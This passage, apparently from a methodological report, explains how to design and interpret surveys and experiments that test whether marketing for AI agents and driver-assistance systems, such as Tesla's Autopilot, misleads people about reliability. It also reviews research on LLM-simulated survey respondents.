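"Set it and forget it" hides the effect because it makes much the same claim as the line in dispute. With 400 people in each group, the confidence interval around a 5-point difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so Courier's maker could say that the survey found no effect. The court noted a similar problem in a trademark case, *Western Publishing v. Publications International* (1995), where the control product was arguably more infringing than the defendant's. The warning inflates the effect because it makes the control group think the product is less reliable than they would if the company had left out the slogan.

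When the survey tests a description, the best control usually replaces it with a truthful phrase of similar length and tone. Deleting the description can leave a gap in the layout or make the page less appealing. The complaint may also be about several elements together, such as the slogan, a "99% accurate" badge and a picture of someone asleep while Courier works. In that case, a control that removes only the slogan will probably understate the effect, because the badge and the picture still suggest that nobody needs to check. Diamond and colleagues recommend more than one control group when it is unclear which element causes the effect. The researcher could remove the slogan for one group and all three elements for another. A bare advertisement that gives only the product's name is a reasonable control for measuring the effect of the entire page, but it can't isolate the effect of any one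 phrase.

Demonstration videos are harder to design controls for because the disputed element is often something the company left out. If the complaint is that an editor cut the moment when a person corrected Courier's booking, the control is the same video with that moment restored. If the complaint is that the company chose an unusually easy task, the control should show a typical task with the same narrator, length and polish. If the control group saw no video, the survey couldn't separate the effect of the editing from the effect of watching any demonstration. A control video in which Courier fails can also mislead. If Courier completes about two-thirds of its tasks, a single clip of a failure makes it look much less reliable than it is, whereas three clips with one failure would be about right.

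A researcher can't remove a product's name, only replace it, and any replacement has associations of its own. In *Indianapolis Colts v. Metropolitan Baltimore Football Club* (1994), a dispute over a team that wanted to call itself the Colts, the survey used "Baltimore Horses" as a control, and the court recognised that this was a less attractive name. For an agent called "AutoClerk", a control name such as "HelperBot Beta" would suggest an unfinished product and so inflate the measured effect of "AutoClerk". A rival's name would bring in the rival's reputation. It is safer to test how much people like several replacement names, then use at least two. When a product is famous, as Tesla's Autopilot is, people's answers to its name also reflect what they have heard about the product over the years.

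### Asking about reliability as a rate

To compare belief with performance, the researcher has to ask for a number that a product test can also produce, such as how many of 100 tasks people expect Courier to get right. The share of people who think Courier needs no checking does not show how reliable they believe it is, because a person may expect it to get 85 of 100 tasks right and still think checking isn't worth the trouble.

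After the questions about the message, each respondent could read short descriptions of the tasks, such as booking a return flight within a budget or moving a dentist's appointment, along with a definition of success. The question would then be: "Suppose 100 customers each give Courier one task like these, and nobody checks or corrects its work. How many of the 100 tasks do you think it would complete correctly?" With this wording, respondents are asked for their own belief, which may be lower than what they think the company claimed.

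Respondents should type a number from 0 to 100 or choose "don't know", rather than pick from a list of ranges. Diamond and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use the choices to judge what a normal answer would be. If four of five ranges were above 90, many people would conclude that most agents score above 90. A slider that starts at 50 or 100 could have a similar effect.

Suppose that tests on the same kinds of task put Courier's measured reliability at 68 out of 100. The control group's average answer is 74 and the test group's is 85. These figures are again invented. The calculation is:

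- total overestimate after seeing the real page: 85 − 68 = 17 points
- overestimate without the disputed line: 74 − 68 = 6 points
- added by the line: 85 − 74 = 11 points

Courier's maker is therefore responsible for at most 11 of the 17 points. The other 6 reflect earlier beliefs or the rest of the page. If each group has 400 people and individual answers have a standard deviation of 22 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point estimate is about 8 to 14.

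The 11-point message effect is also more robust than the 17-point total overestimate. If a panel is more optimistic about AI than the public, both group averages may be too high by a similar amount, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels the error. The error does not cancel in the total overestimate, which compares people's answers with a product test. Error in the test also affects the total overestimate but not the message effect. If the test score of 68 came from a single run of 100 tasks, its 95% interval would be roughly 59 to 77, and the total overestimate could be anywhere from 8 to 26 points even if the survey average were exact.

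The measure must also be able to show underestimation. Suppose an update raises Courier's measured reliability to 92 while people's answers stay the same. The control group now underestimates Courier by 18 points and the test group by 7. The line still raises estimates by 11 points, but it now makes them more accurate. A critic who reported only the 11-point increase would make a useful advertisement look harmful.

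A one-sided measure can show overestimation even when the group's average estimate is correct. If the true figure is 68 and half of a group answers 58 and the other half 78, the errors cancel, but a researcher who scored every underestimate as zero would report an average overestimate of 5 points. Likewise, the answer choices should not start at "usually reliable", because people who think the agent fails most of the time would have no answer that fits their view.

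The researcher should also report what share of each group answered 97 or more, because an average doesn't show how many people would stop checking. In the earlier example of a $60 mistake and a $2 check, checking stops being worthwhile only when the error rate is below one in thirty. A person whose answer rises from 74 to 85 should therefore still check every order, but one whose answer rises from 90 to 98 would stop.

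### Objections to perception surveys

Survey respondents read a page because someone is paying them to, while a real buyer may glance at the headline and subscribe. This difference could bias the result in either direction. A careful reader may find a reassurance that a buyer would miss, or may dwell on a slogan that a buyer would ignore. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because both groups read with the same unusual attention. It helps to let people scroll and leave the page when they like, and to show it among other pages. This problem is smaller for an AI subscription than for a cereal box, since people buy the subscription on a screen, as in the survey.

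What people predict in a survey about their own behavior is not evidence of what they do. Diamond and colleagues warn that such predictions are unlikely to be accurate when people have little experience of the situation. "Would you check Courier's bookings?" is therefore a weak question, particularly for people who have never used an agent.

Companies often complain that a survey's questions were leading. If both groups answered the same questions, a leading question can't by itself explain why their answers differ, but it can hide a real effect by leaving too little room for a difference to appear. If a question as lopsided as the one in *Vidal Sassoon* had pushed 95% of Courier's control group towards the no-checking answer, the disputed line could have added at most 5 percentage points.

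Paid panels attract people who answer surveys often, quickly and sometimes dishonestly. Researchers can block duplicate entries, ask respondents whether they have taken earlier surveys on the same subject, and remove people who type nonsense. One court questioned a survey partly because the survey's expert had kept answers such as "cool" and "LOL".

Chatbots have made the problem worse. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, notes that ordinary respondents also often use chatbots to write their answers. If a fifth of the answers in both of Courier's groups came from chatbots that ignored the page, the net takeaway rate would fall from 18 points to 14.4. Chatbots that did read the page could distort the result less predictably. Removing everyone who used a chatbot could also skew the sample, because they may be the same people who would let an agent work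 unchecked.

Respondents who already use the product have learned about its reliability from experience, so seeing the page again may not change their minds. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in each group are customers, and the disputed line adds 2 points among them but about 23 points among everyone else. The overall increase is still about 18 points, which describes neither customers nor non-customers well. It is better to include customers and report their results separately than to leave them out. Excluding them would give a clearer answer about new buyers, but a company's messages can also persuade existing customers to hand over more work.

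### Language models as respondents

A language model can simulate 800 survey respondents in minutes. The researcher describes a person to it, such as a 44-year-old nurse who has never used an agent, shows it the page and records its answer. Survey companies such as Qualtrics have begun to offer such panels. If these panels could replace people, a company could test every slogan before publishing it, and a regulator could do the same afterwards.

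A perception survey has to estimate a difference between two groups, and language models can simulate realistic answers without estimating that difference accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on eleven ways of encouraging climate action. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions trained on human data, but they missed the true average effects by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error. That error would be half of Courier's 18-point effect. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

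The models in that study were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and far behind the best models of late 2026. They also made their largest errors when predicting what people did rather than what they believed, and a takeaway is more like a belief. A current model might therefore predict a net takeaway rate considerably better, but showing this would require testing it on perception surveys whose results it has not seen.

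The survey has to get the size of an effect right as well as its direction. Few people would doubt that "Hand it over and move on" makes some readers less inclined to check, but they would dispute whether the effect is 5 points or 18. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a human experiment but did not consistently match their size.

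Simulated respondents may be especially unreliable for new products. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reviews earlier research in which simulated answers came within about 4 points of human ones on a frequently polled question, but missed by roughly 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. A question about a new product's slogan is closer to the second case. Simulated respondents can also be too favourable. In *Tastes without distinction*, they reported liking more kinds of art than the real people they stood in for. A model may also draw on information about how often agents fail that people new to agents don't have.

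Adding human answers to a simulated panel makes its estimates more accurate. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), the typical error in the estimated effects on individuals fell from 0.224 to 0.112 once human answers made up a quarter of the data. Tigre and Souto argue that nobody should trust a simulated panel without human answers to the question at issue. But a researcher who has recruited 200 people and shown them both versions of Courier's page has already done most of the work of a human survey, and recruiting another 600 from an online panel is fairly cheap.

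The stronger case is for using models before the survey begins. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared 14,000 simulated Europeans with the real people they were based on and found that the simulated answers varied along about five dimensions, while the human answers varied along nearly ten. It concludes that simulated respondents can help with testing questionnaires and exploring the likely direction of results, but cannot stand in for individuals. *Synthetic Surveys as Early Stage Analytical Tools for Survey Work in Litigation* (2026), from the litigation consultancy Brattle, similarly treats simulated respondents as a way to plan a human survey or partly replace a pilot, rather than as evidence. Even *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), written by the developers of one simulation method, says that synthetic answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential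 decisions". For Courier, a model could flag which of forty drafts of the closed question use "checking" ambiguously, before fifty people try out the best one.

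## Surveys of what product names suggest

The best-studied product names in automation are those of driver-assistance systems. Several carmakers sold similar systems under very different names, so researchers could compare what each name suggested. They also knew how drivers ought to behave, because these are Level 2 systems on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed together, but the driver has to keep watching the road, so anyone who thinks it is safe to read a book while using one is mistaken.

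### Five names without brands

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers, conducted for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund. In October and November 2018, interviewers asked each driver about two of five system names, picked at random. They did not mention the brands or describe the systems, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). For each name, they asked whether certain actions would be safe while the system was on, such as taking one's hands off the wheel, looking at scenery, texting or napping.

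| Name | Carmaker | Thought hands-off driving safe | Did the system permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% | No |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% | No |
| Driving Assistant Plus | BMW | 27% | No |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% | Yes, in certain conditions |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi, Acura | 21% | No |

"Autopilot" also had the highest share of respondents who thought each of the other behaviours was safe. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* lists 34% for talking on a mobile phone, 16% for texting and 8% for watching a film. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

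Random assignment makes this good evidence that the name changed people's answers. Each name received about 800 answers (2,005 × 2 ÷ 5), so the 15-point gap between "Autopilot" and "ProPilot Assist" has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20 points. The size of the effect depends on the comparison name. "ProPilot Assist" also contains the word "pilot", so comparing it with "Autopilot" probably understates the effect of that word. The gap with "Traffic Jam Assist" is 27 points, but that name refers to slow, limited driving, which may have made people more cautious. A plain label such as "driver-assistance system B" would have been a useful sixth name.

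Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead, so "yes" is the right answer to the hands-off question for that system. The share answering "yes" was 27% each for BMW's system and Super Cruise, but the answer was wrong for BMW's. Most people therefore underestimated what Super Cruise allows. Counting every "yes" as a misunderstanding would score the Super Cruise answers backwards. Texting and napping allow cleaner comparisons because they were unsafe with all five systems.

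The survey hid the brand, but Autopilot was already famous, so some of the 48% may reflect news stories or Tesla's other marketing. The survey also tested each name on its own, whereas a buyer would also see a description and warnings and talk to a salesperson. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, tested a name together with on-road training in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*.

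### Which words matter

A smaller study, *What's in a Name* (Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, 2017), used an online survey to ask how much automation people expected from the names of driving features. People expected less automation from names containing "Cruise". "Assist" confused some people, who could not tell whether the system was assisting the driver or the other way around.

In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, Nees (2018) had an online sample of drivers rate 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). They rated steering, accelerating and braking, and monitoring the road separately. Several terms implied a division of work that did not match their technical definitions or what the cars could do. Asking about monitoring separately is a good idea for AI products too, since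 people may expect an agent to do all the work and still expect to check that work themselves.

Teoh's results fit the finding about "Cruise", but they suggest that the effect of "Assist" depends on the other words in the name. The three names containing "Assist" or "Assistant" ranged from 21% to 33%, as wide a range as for all the names other than Autopilot.

From 7 January 2027, Britain will nonetheless prohibit companies from using eight specified terms to promote vehicles that it has not authorised as self-driving, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). The government also commissioned a representative survey of British adults, published as the Department for Transport's *Public understanding of vehicle automation terms* (2026). Respondents answered questions about general terms and brands, covering how attentive the driver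 must be and who is legally responsible.

### Tesla's survey of German owners

Tesla commissioned a survey that seems to show that the name "Autopilot" misleads hardly anyone. For puls Marktforschung's *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), 675 German Tesla owners answered seven yes-or-no questions online in November 2016. In answer to the last question, only 7% said the name had made them believe that the car was fully autonomous and did not need a driver to supervise it.

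The questionnaire had given owners the answer before they reached the seventh question. It had asked whether they knew Tesla's warnings about proper use. It had then quoted the notice that owners must accept before using Autopilot, which tells them to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and a similar message that appears whenever they switch it on. In response to the sixth question, 98% said they had understood from these communications that the driver must stay in control at all times. Most owners would therefore have come close to contradicting themselves if they had answered yes to the seventh.

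The last question also covered only the belief that the car is fully autonomous, so an owner who thought it was fine to look away for half a minute on a motorway could honestly answer no. And respondents had to identify the cause of their own belief, which people often can't do. An owner with an exaggerated idea of Autopilot might attribute it to a demonstration video or a friend, or not realise it was exaggerated.

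Without a control, even the 7% is hard to interpret. Perhaps 7% of owners would have given the same answer about any name, and "Autopilot" had no effect. Or perhaps many more had once believed it, but the first six questions discouraged them from saying so. Yea-saying, at least, does not bias the result in Tesla's favour, since a tendency to agree would raise the 7%. The survey is decent evidence that owners recognised the warnings when they saw them again, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of the name.

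A better survey would have asked about the name before giving any warning. It would also have asked which behaviours are safe, as Teoh did, and left the researcher to infer the cause by comparing groups.

### Owners or prospective buyers

Tesla fairly objected that the people in Teoh's survey were not Tesla owners. *Study: Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology* (Sumagaysay, 2019) quotes the company as saying that it would be inaccurate to treat the survey as representative of people with experience of Autopilot. Only 9% to 20% of respondents said that their car had at least one crash-avoidance feature, and fewer had driven a car with a Level 2 system available. IIHS replied that it had wanted to know how the general public understands the names. Tesla has since lost a case in California over the name Autopilot.

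Tesla also joked that anyone who opposes "Autopilot" should presumably oppose "automobile" too. A word's literal meaning is indeed poor evidence of what people take from it, which is a reason to run surveys like Teoh's.

In a later survey, conducted in 2021, IIHS researchers questioned 604 owners who regularly used one of three systems (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). The table compares their answers with those of Teoh's general sample.

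| System | General drivers, 2018: hands-off driving is safe | Regular users, 2021: safe for a few seconds | Regular users, 2021: comfortable not watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 47% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist | 33% | 26% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 74% | 53% |

The figures for Super Cruise support Tesla's point about method. The name suggests little to non-owners, but owners have learned that they can take their hands off the wheel, so a survey of non-owners would be a bad guide to what owners believe. The figures for Autopilot do not support the conclusion Tesla wanted, since owners were about as likely as non-owners to think brief hands-off driving safe. This close match depends partly on the question's wording, because only 29% of Autopilot users thought it safe for longer than a few seconds. But the 42% figure for owners is still six times the 7% in Tesla's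 own survey. Those two surveys differ in country, year and question, but both asked owners, so the choice of respondents alone can't explain Tesla's low figure.

These findings don't show that names caused the owners' beliefs. Super Cruise has the more modest name but the higher rates. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), IIHS suggested that design and marketing both contributed, noting that Super Cruise commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age, with a quarter of Autopilot users under 35, compared with 4% of Super Cruise users. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of the drivers from those of the systems.

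Some of the answers are also odd. Vice's *People Think Their Cars Are Self-Driving Even Though They’re Not, Study Finds* argues that owners understand "self-driving" more loosely than engineers do. It notes that only 36% of Autopilot users thought it safe to look away for more than a few seconds, although 42% were comfortable not watching the road. Six percent of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes sleep while driving with the system switched off, and some of them presumably answered carelessly.

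Surveys of whether a name misleads buyers should sample people who are thinking of buying, a group that Teoh's sample of all drivers only approximates. Research on whether people misuse the product has to study owners. To connect the two questions, researchers could survey buyers before delivery and again after six months. If the name's effect disappears within a week of use, it may still have influenced the purchase, but it probably explains little of how people drive the car later.

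### From "Autopilot" to "Copilot" and "Deep Research"

The percentages for car names can't be applied to AI products, but researchers can use Teoh's method to study names like "Copilot". A copilot is a qualified pilot who can fly the aircraft alone, though the captain remains in charge. The name could therefore suggest that the user must supervise, that the assistant is as competent as a professional, or both. A survey with questions only about who is in charge would show whether people think they must supervise, but not how competent they think the assistant is.

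The name "Agent" may suggest independence more than accuracy. A travel agent acts for clients without consulting them at every step, and people may expect software called an agent to do the same, whether or not they expect it to be accurate. "Deep Research", which OpenAI and Google have both used to name features that search the web and write reports, suggests thoroughness. A natural survey question for this name is how many of 100 statements in a report the cited sources would support, because researchers can check the answers by counting the supported statements.

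AI product names are harder to study than the names of driving systems for two reasons. Carmakers gave similar systems different names, whereas AI companies often give different systems the same name, so the same belief about "Deep Research" may be accurate for one company's product and too optimistic for another's. AI agents also have no equivalent of keeping one's eyes on the road, because only some of an agent's work is worth checking. A survey therefore has to describe a particular case, such as sending a report to a client without opening any of its sources. Researchers could give all respondents the same short description of the product and vary only the name, with "assistant" and a plain label among the alternatives.

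One experiment did include a name with "AI" in it. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of a German road research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot" and "AI Drive", and the other saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode" and "Autonomous Mode". The group with descriptive names answered 73% of the questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group. But the group with descriptive names also saw reminders such as "Please supervise and correct", and more than half of its members said they had relied on these, so the experiment can't show how much the names contributed.

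The study is also weak evidence about the effect of the word "AI". "AI Drive" referred to a Level 4 system, which does not need a driver to supervise it while it is operating, so there was little room to overestimate it. Descriptive names did not eliminate confusion either. Only 6 of the 19 people who saw them could put the systems in order of automation, compared with none in the other group.

### General polls of trust

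Critics of AI marketing sometimes cite polls showing that many people trust AI or overestimate its abilities. These polls can show that a belief is common, but without a control group they can't show that marketing caused it.

Polls about cars also fail to isolate the effect of a product name. According to Self Drive News' *AAA Survey Shows Increasing Apprehension Toward Fully Self-Driving Vehicles*, 22% of Americans expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT, or Pilot Assist" to drive without supervision. The question grouped three names and had no control, so the result does not show whether one name accounted for most of the 22%, or whether people would have said the same of a system with no name. J.D. Power (2022) found that 56% of respondents classed driver-assistance technology already on sale as fully self-driving, but this result does not link the misconception to any company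 or advertisement.

The survey result may partly reflect the question. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) argued that the previous year's edition of the survey had asked a badly formed question about definitions, and that a correct version would have used engineering terms most drivers don't know. A poll on trust in AI is even more open to interpretation, since one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of medical scans.

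Survey results also depend on who is included. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) analysed trust in vehicle automation only among licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of it. That is reasonable for a study of informed attitudes, but in J.D. Power's poll, people who said they knew "nothing at all" about automated vehicles were better at defining them. Excluding such people could therefore make a misunderstanding look more common than it is.

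Asking people whether they have seen an advertisement does not solve the problem, because companies aim advertisements at people who already like the product. Suppose half the public are enthusiasts, 70% of whom trust AI agents, and half are newcomers, 30% of whom do. An advertisement reaches 80% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the newcomers and changes nobody's mind. Among people who saw it, 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% trust agents. Among those who did not, 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38% do. The poll would show a 24-point gap even though the advertisement had no effect.

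Running the same poll before and after a campaign is a little better, but news coverage and the products also change over those months. If trust in agents rose by ten points in a year when agents also became much more reliable, the increase might be a sensible response to that improvement.

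## Driving experiments that changed the description and watched behaviour

To find out whether a product's description changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the description and watch people use the product. The fullest experiment of this kind tested driver assistance. In 2019, Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness taught 90 people about the same car under two different names and watched them drive it on a motorway near Washington. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published the results in 2020.

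### One car under two names

The car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, the hands-free system from Teoh's survey. The researchers covered the logos and never mentioned the system's real name. For half the participants, they called it "DriveAssist" and used materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. For the other half, they called it "AutonoDrive" and used materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Within each half, a third read a glossy booklet, a third watched a video of about seven minutes, and a third sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a freeway. This made six groups of 15. None of the participants had driven a car with a Level 2 system before.

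The two versions differed in pictures and delivery as well as wording. The driver in the DriveAssist booklet kept her hands on her lap near the wheel, while the driver in the AutonoDrive booklet smiled with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly and flatly. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

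Singer and Jenness state that neither version omitted important safety information or contained anything false. This is slightly too generous to the AutonoDrive materials, which called a Level 2 system "self-driving" and "autonomous". In the passages they print side by side, only the DriveAssist text tells drivers not to use a hand-held device. Both texts told drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over at any time. The experiment therefore tested an exaggerated label and an upbeat presentation together, while keeping the main warnings the same.

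The experiment also had no neutral description of the car for comparison. If the AutonoDrive group expected more of the car, the AutonoDrive materials may have raised expectations, the DriveAssist materials may have lowered them, or both. Researchers told Singer and Jenness that many participants had arrived overestimating how much the car could drive itself, so both sets of materials may have lowered expectations, the DriveAssist set more so.

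### Beliefs before the drive

After the training, participants chose one of four statements about the driver's role. All but two of the 90 chose the correct one, which said they could take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. If this had been the only measure, the choice of description would have seemed harmless.

The questionnaire then described 18 driving situations and asked whether the system would control speed and stay in its lane "without the driver doing anything". The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven of them. Eight further questions described possible collisions, and in all eight the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would act to avoid the collision. The table gives the share of each group who thought the system would probably or definitely cope, before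 and after driving.

| Situation | DriveAssist, before | AutonoDrive, before | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows for a tight curve when the set speed is too fast | 27% | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| Slows when the speed limit drops | 30% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| Avoids a car alongside that moves into the lane | 4% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Avoids a car that cuts in and leaves a very small gap | 40% | 67% | 71% | 82% |
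| Avoids a slower motorcycle ahead | 53% | 82% | 76% | 80% |

The clearest false belief was about the car alongside. The system responds only to vehicles in front, and both sets of materials included this limitation. Yet before the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group expected the system to avoid a collision with the car alongside, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group. With 45 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 38-point difference is about 22 to 53 points.

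Other differences are harder to call overestimation, because Singer and Jenness were not evaluating Super Cruise and did not test how often it avoids motorcycles. They judged that it would probably not do enough in most of the collision scenarios, but the AutonoDrive group's greater confidence about some of the remaining scenarios may have been justified.

Singer and Jenness found significant differences in seven of 18 control scenarios and all eight collision scenarios, but they used one-tailed tests for these questions, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Doubling the p-values leaves five of the seven control scenarios and all eight collision scenarios significant. They did not correct for asking 26 questions, but chance alone would produce only one or two significant results at the 5% level, and they found 15. However, the same people answered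 every question, so a few unusually confident participants could have shifted the results on many questions.

A significant result also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference. After the drive, 11% of each group thought the system would avoid a deer walking towards the lane, but the groups still differed significantly (p = 0.024) because the test used the full scale of answers, including the difference between "probably will not" and "definitely will not". Singer and Jenness's percentages lean slightly away from AutonoDrive in five of the 11 control scenarios without a significant difference, including heavy rain and heavy snow, although they write that all 11 leaned towards it.

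### Why the general question missed the difference

Participants had just read or heard the answer to the question about the driver's role, so they could repeat it without working out what the car would do on a particular stretch of road. Someone can sincerely accept the rule "always pay attention" and still believe that the car will swerve if another car drifts towards it. Tesla's survey of German owners had the same weakness.

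The two groups also did not differ significantly on general questions about trust, which asked how far they trusted the system to hold its lane and speed (p = 0.63) and how confident they were that it would work as described (p = 0.59). They did differ in how far they trusted it to avoid conflicts with other vehicles (p = 0.035), a question closer to a specific scenario.

For an AI agent, "Do you need to check its work?" is similar to the question about the driver's role. A scenario question for the hypothetical Courier could be, "Courier books a flight, and a week later the airline moves it by three hours. If you do nothing, will Courier notice and fix your hotel booking?" The questions should also cover things Courier can do, so that a respondent who answers "no" every time doesn't get a perfect score.

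The scenarios also need to cover risky behaviour by the user. Before driving, 65% of the AutonoDrive group said they would be more willing to eat while driving if they had the system, compared with 27% of the DriveAssist group. For talking on a hand-held phone, the figures were 45% and 13%. The phone result is weaker evidence about emphasis than the eating result, because the DriveAssist group may have been the only one told not to use a hand-held device. Both results are only participants' predictions of their own behaviour, so what they did on the road matters more.

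### Hands, feet and an unexpected handoff

Each participant then drove about 31 miles with a researcher in the passenger seat. Both groups used the system for 92% to 93% of the route, but they behaved differently while it was on. In four two-minute video samples, the AutonoDrive group had both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. The gap was wider soon after participants first switched the system on, at 81% to 61%. Over the whole drive, the AutonoDrive group had their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the DriveAssist group.

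This is good evidence that the materials changed behaviour, but not that they caused misuse. The correct answer about the driver's role had said that drivers could take their hands and feet off the controls, but looking away from the road would have been misuse. Singer and Jenness did not analyse where people looked, and the car's camera would have warned anyone who looked away for several seconds.

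The closest thing to a test of over-reliance came near the end of the mapped road, when the system gave control back without advance notice. The car beeped, a light on the steering wheel flashed red, and the driver had to take hold of the wheel. Most drivers did so within four seconds, but 15 took longer, up to 12 seconds.

The evidence that the AutonoDrive materials slowed responses is thin, although the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study lists slow responses among their effects. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to respond, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group, but in a sample this small that is probably about nine people against two. The planned analysis used a four-second cut-off and found no significant effect of the description (p = 0.22). The researchers had chosen that cut-off after looking at the handoffs and the spread of response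 times, and moving it to five seconds was another choice made after seeing the data.

The handoff also poorly reproduced what happens when someone drives alone. If a participant did not react promptly, the researcher told them to take the wheel, which cut short the longest delays. Some people may have waited because the expert sitting next to them seemed unconcerned. Others had already had a handoff earlier in the drive, so this one surprised them less.

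### The effect of the live demonstration

The demonstration had a clearer effect on behaviour than on beliefs. Before the drive, the booklet, video and demonstration groups differed significantly on only one of the 18 control scenarios and none of the eight collision scenarios. On the road, people who had seen the demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the booklet group and 49% for the video group. They were also the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds (p = 0.043). Hand position did not differ significantly between the three groups.

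One explanation is that the demonstration group relaxed sooner because they had already watched somebody sit calmly with the system on, even though they gave much the same answers about what it could do. Another is that they had spent more time in the car. A survey taken straight after the demonstration would have missed most of its effect, which Singer and Jenness found by observing the drive.

The people who had both the AutonoDrive message and the live demonstration showed the most confidence. At the start of the drive, they had their hands off the wheel significantly more than any of the three DriveAssist groups. Fifteen people per group are too few to establish whether the enthusiastic message and the demonstration reinforce each other or their separate effects just add up.

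The study also can't isolate the effect of the name. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that its name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% for DriveAssist. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. That may be right, but they report only group totals, so the people who recognised the name as misleading may not be the same people who overestimated the car.

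### Whether driving corrected the first impression

Singer and Jenness expected the two groups to move closer together after using the system. On collisions they did, with only three of the eight differences still significant after the drive. But the gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident, significantly so in five of the eight scenarios, while the AutonoDrive group did not change significantly in any.

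The system does not slow down for a tight curve if the driver has set too high a speed. On the question about this limit, the two groups were 29 points apart before the drive and only 5 afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of wrong answers, averaged over both groups, rose from about 42% to 65%. The smaller gap is misleading on its own, because a researcher who missed this rise would conclude that experience had nearly erased the effect of the materials.

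The drive hardly changed some beliefs. Afterwards, 84% of the DriveAssist group but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system does not respond to cars at its sides, and neither figure had changed significantly. The drive probably taught people little about the system's limits because it took place in dry daylight on a quiet road, and few of them met a situation that the system could not handle. Half an hour of pleasant driving seems to have improved their opinion of the system in general, including in conditions they had not tried.

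### Gaze and collisions in a simulator

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) used a driving simulator for *Introduction matters*, so they could put people in dangerous situations without physical risk. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway trip in a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself under limited conditions but may need the driver to take over. Beforehand, some read an introduction written to raise their trust in the system, and others read one written to lower it. Between events on the trip, they had another task to look at.

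The group with the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they were 1.15 seconds slower on average, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the other group. If each group had 20 people, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about 2% of the time.

This is the strongest evidence that an introduction can lead to worse results as well as more relaxed behaviour, but it has limits as evidence about marketing. A Level 3 car does not require constant attention, so looking away was not misuse, and the harm came from the slow takeover. As with DriveAssist and AutonoDrive, the experiment compared two slanted introductions, so the trust-lowering text may have caused some of the difference by making people unusually careful. Both groups may also have been less cautious than they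 would be on a road, because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody.

### When experience does correct an overstatement

Beggiato and Krems (2013) had earlier found more reassuring results with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front but leaves the steering to the driver. Their 51 participants drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. Beforehand, in three groups of 17, they read either a correct description of the system, an idealised one that left out its problems, or one that added problems which never occurred.

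After driving, all three groups' beliefs moved towards those of the correctly informed group, but their trust changed in different ways. According to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, the doctoral thesis that reports the experiment in full, trust grew steadily among people with the correct description. It also grew among those warned of imaginary problems, although it started lower. Among people who had read the idealised description, trust fell with each drive and did not recover. This group met the same failures as the correctly informed group but had not been told to expect them.

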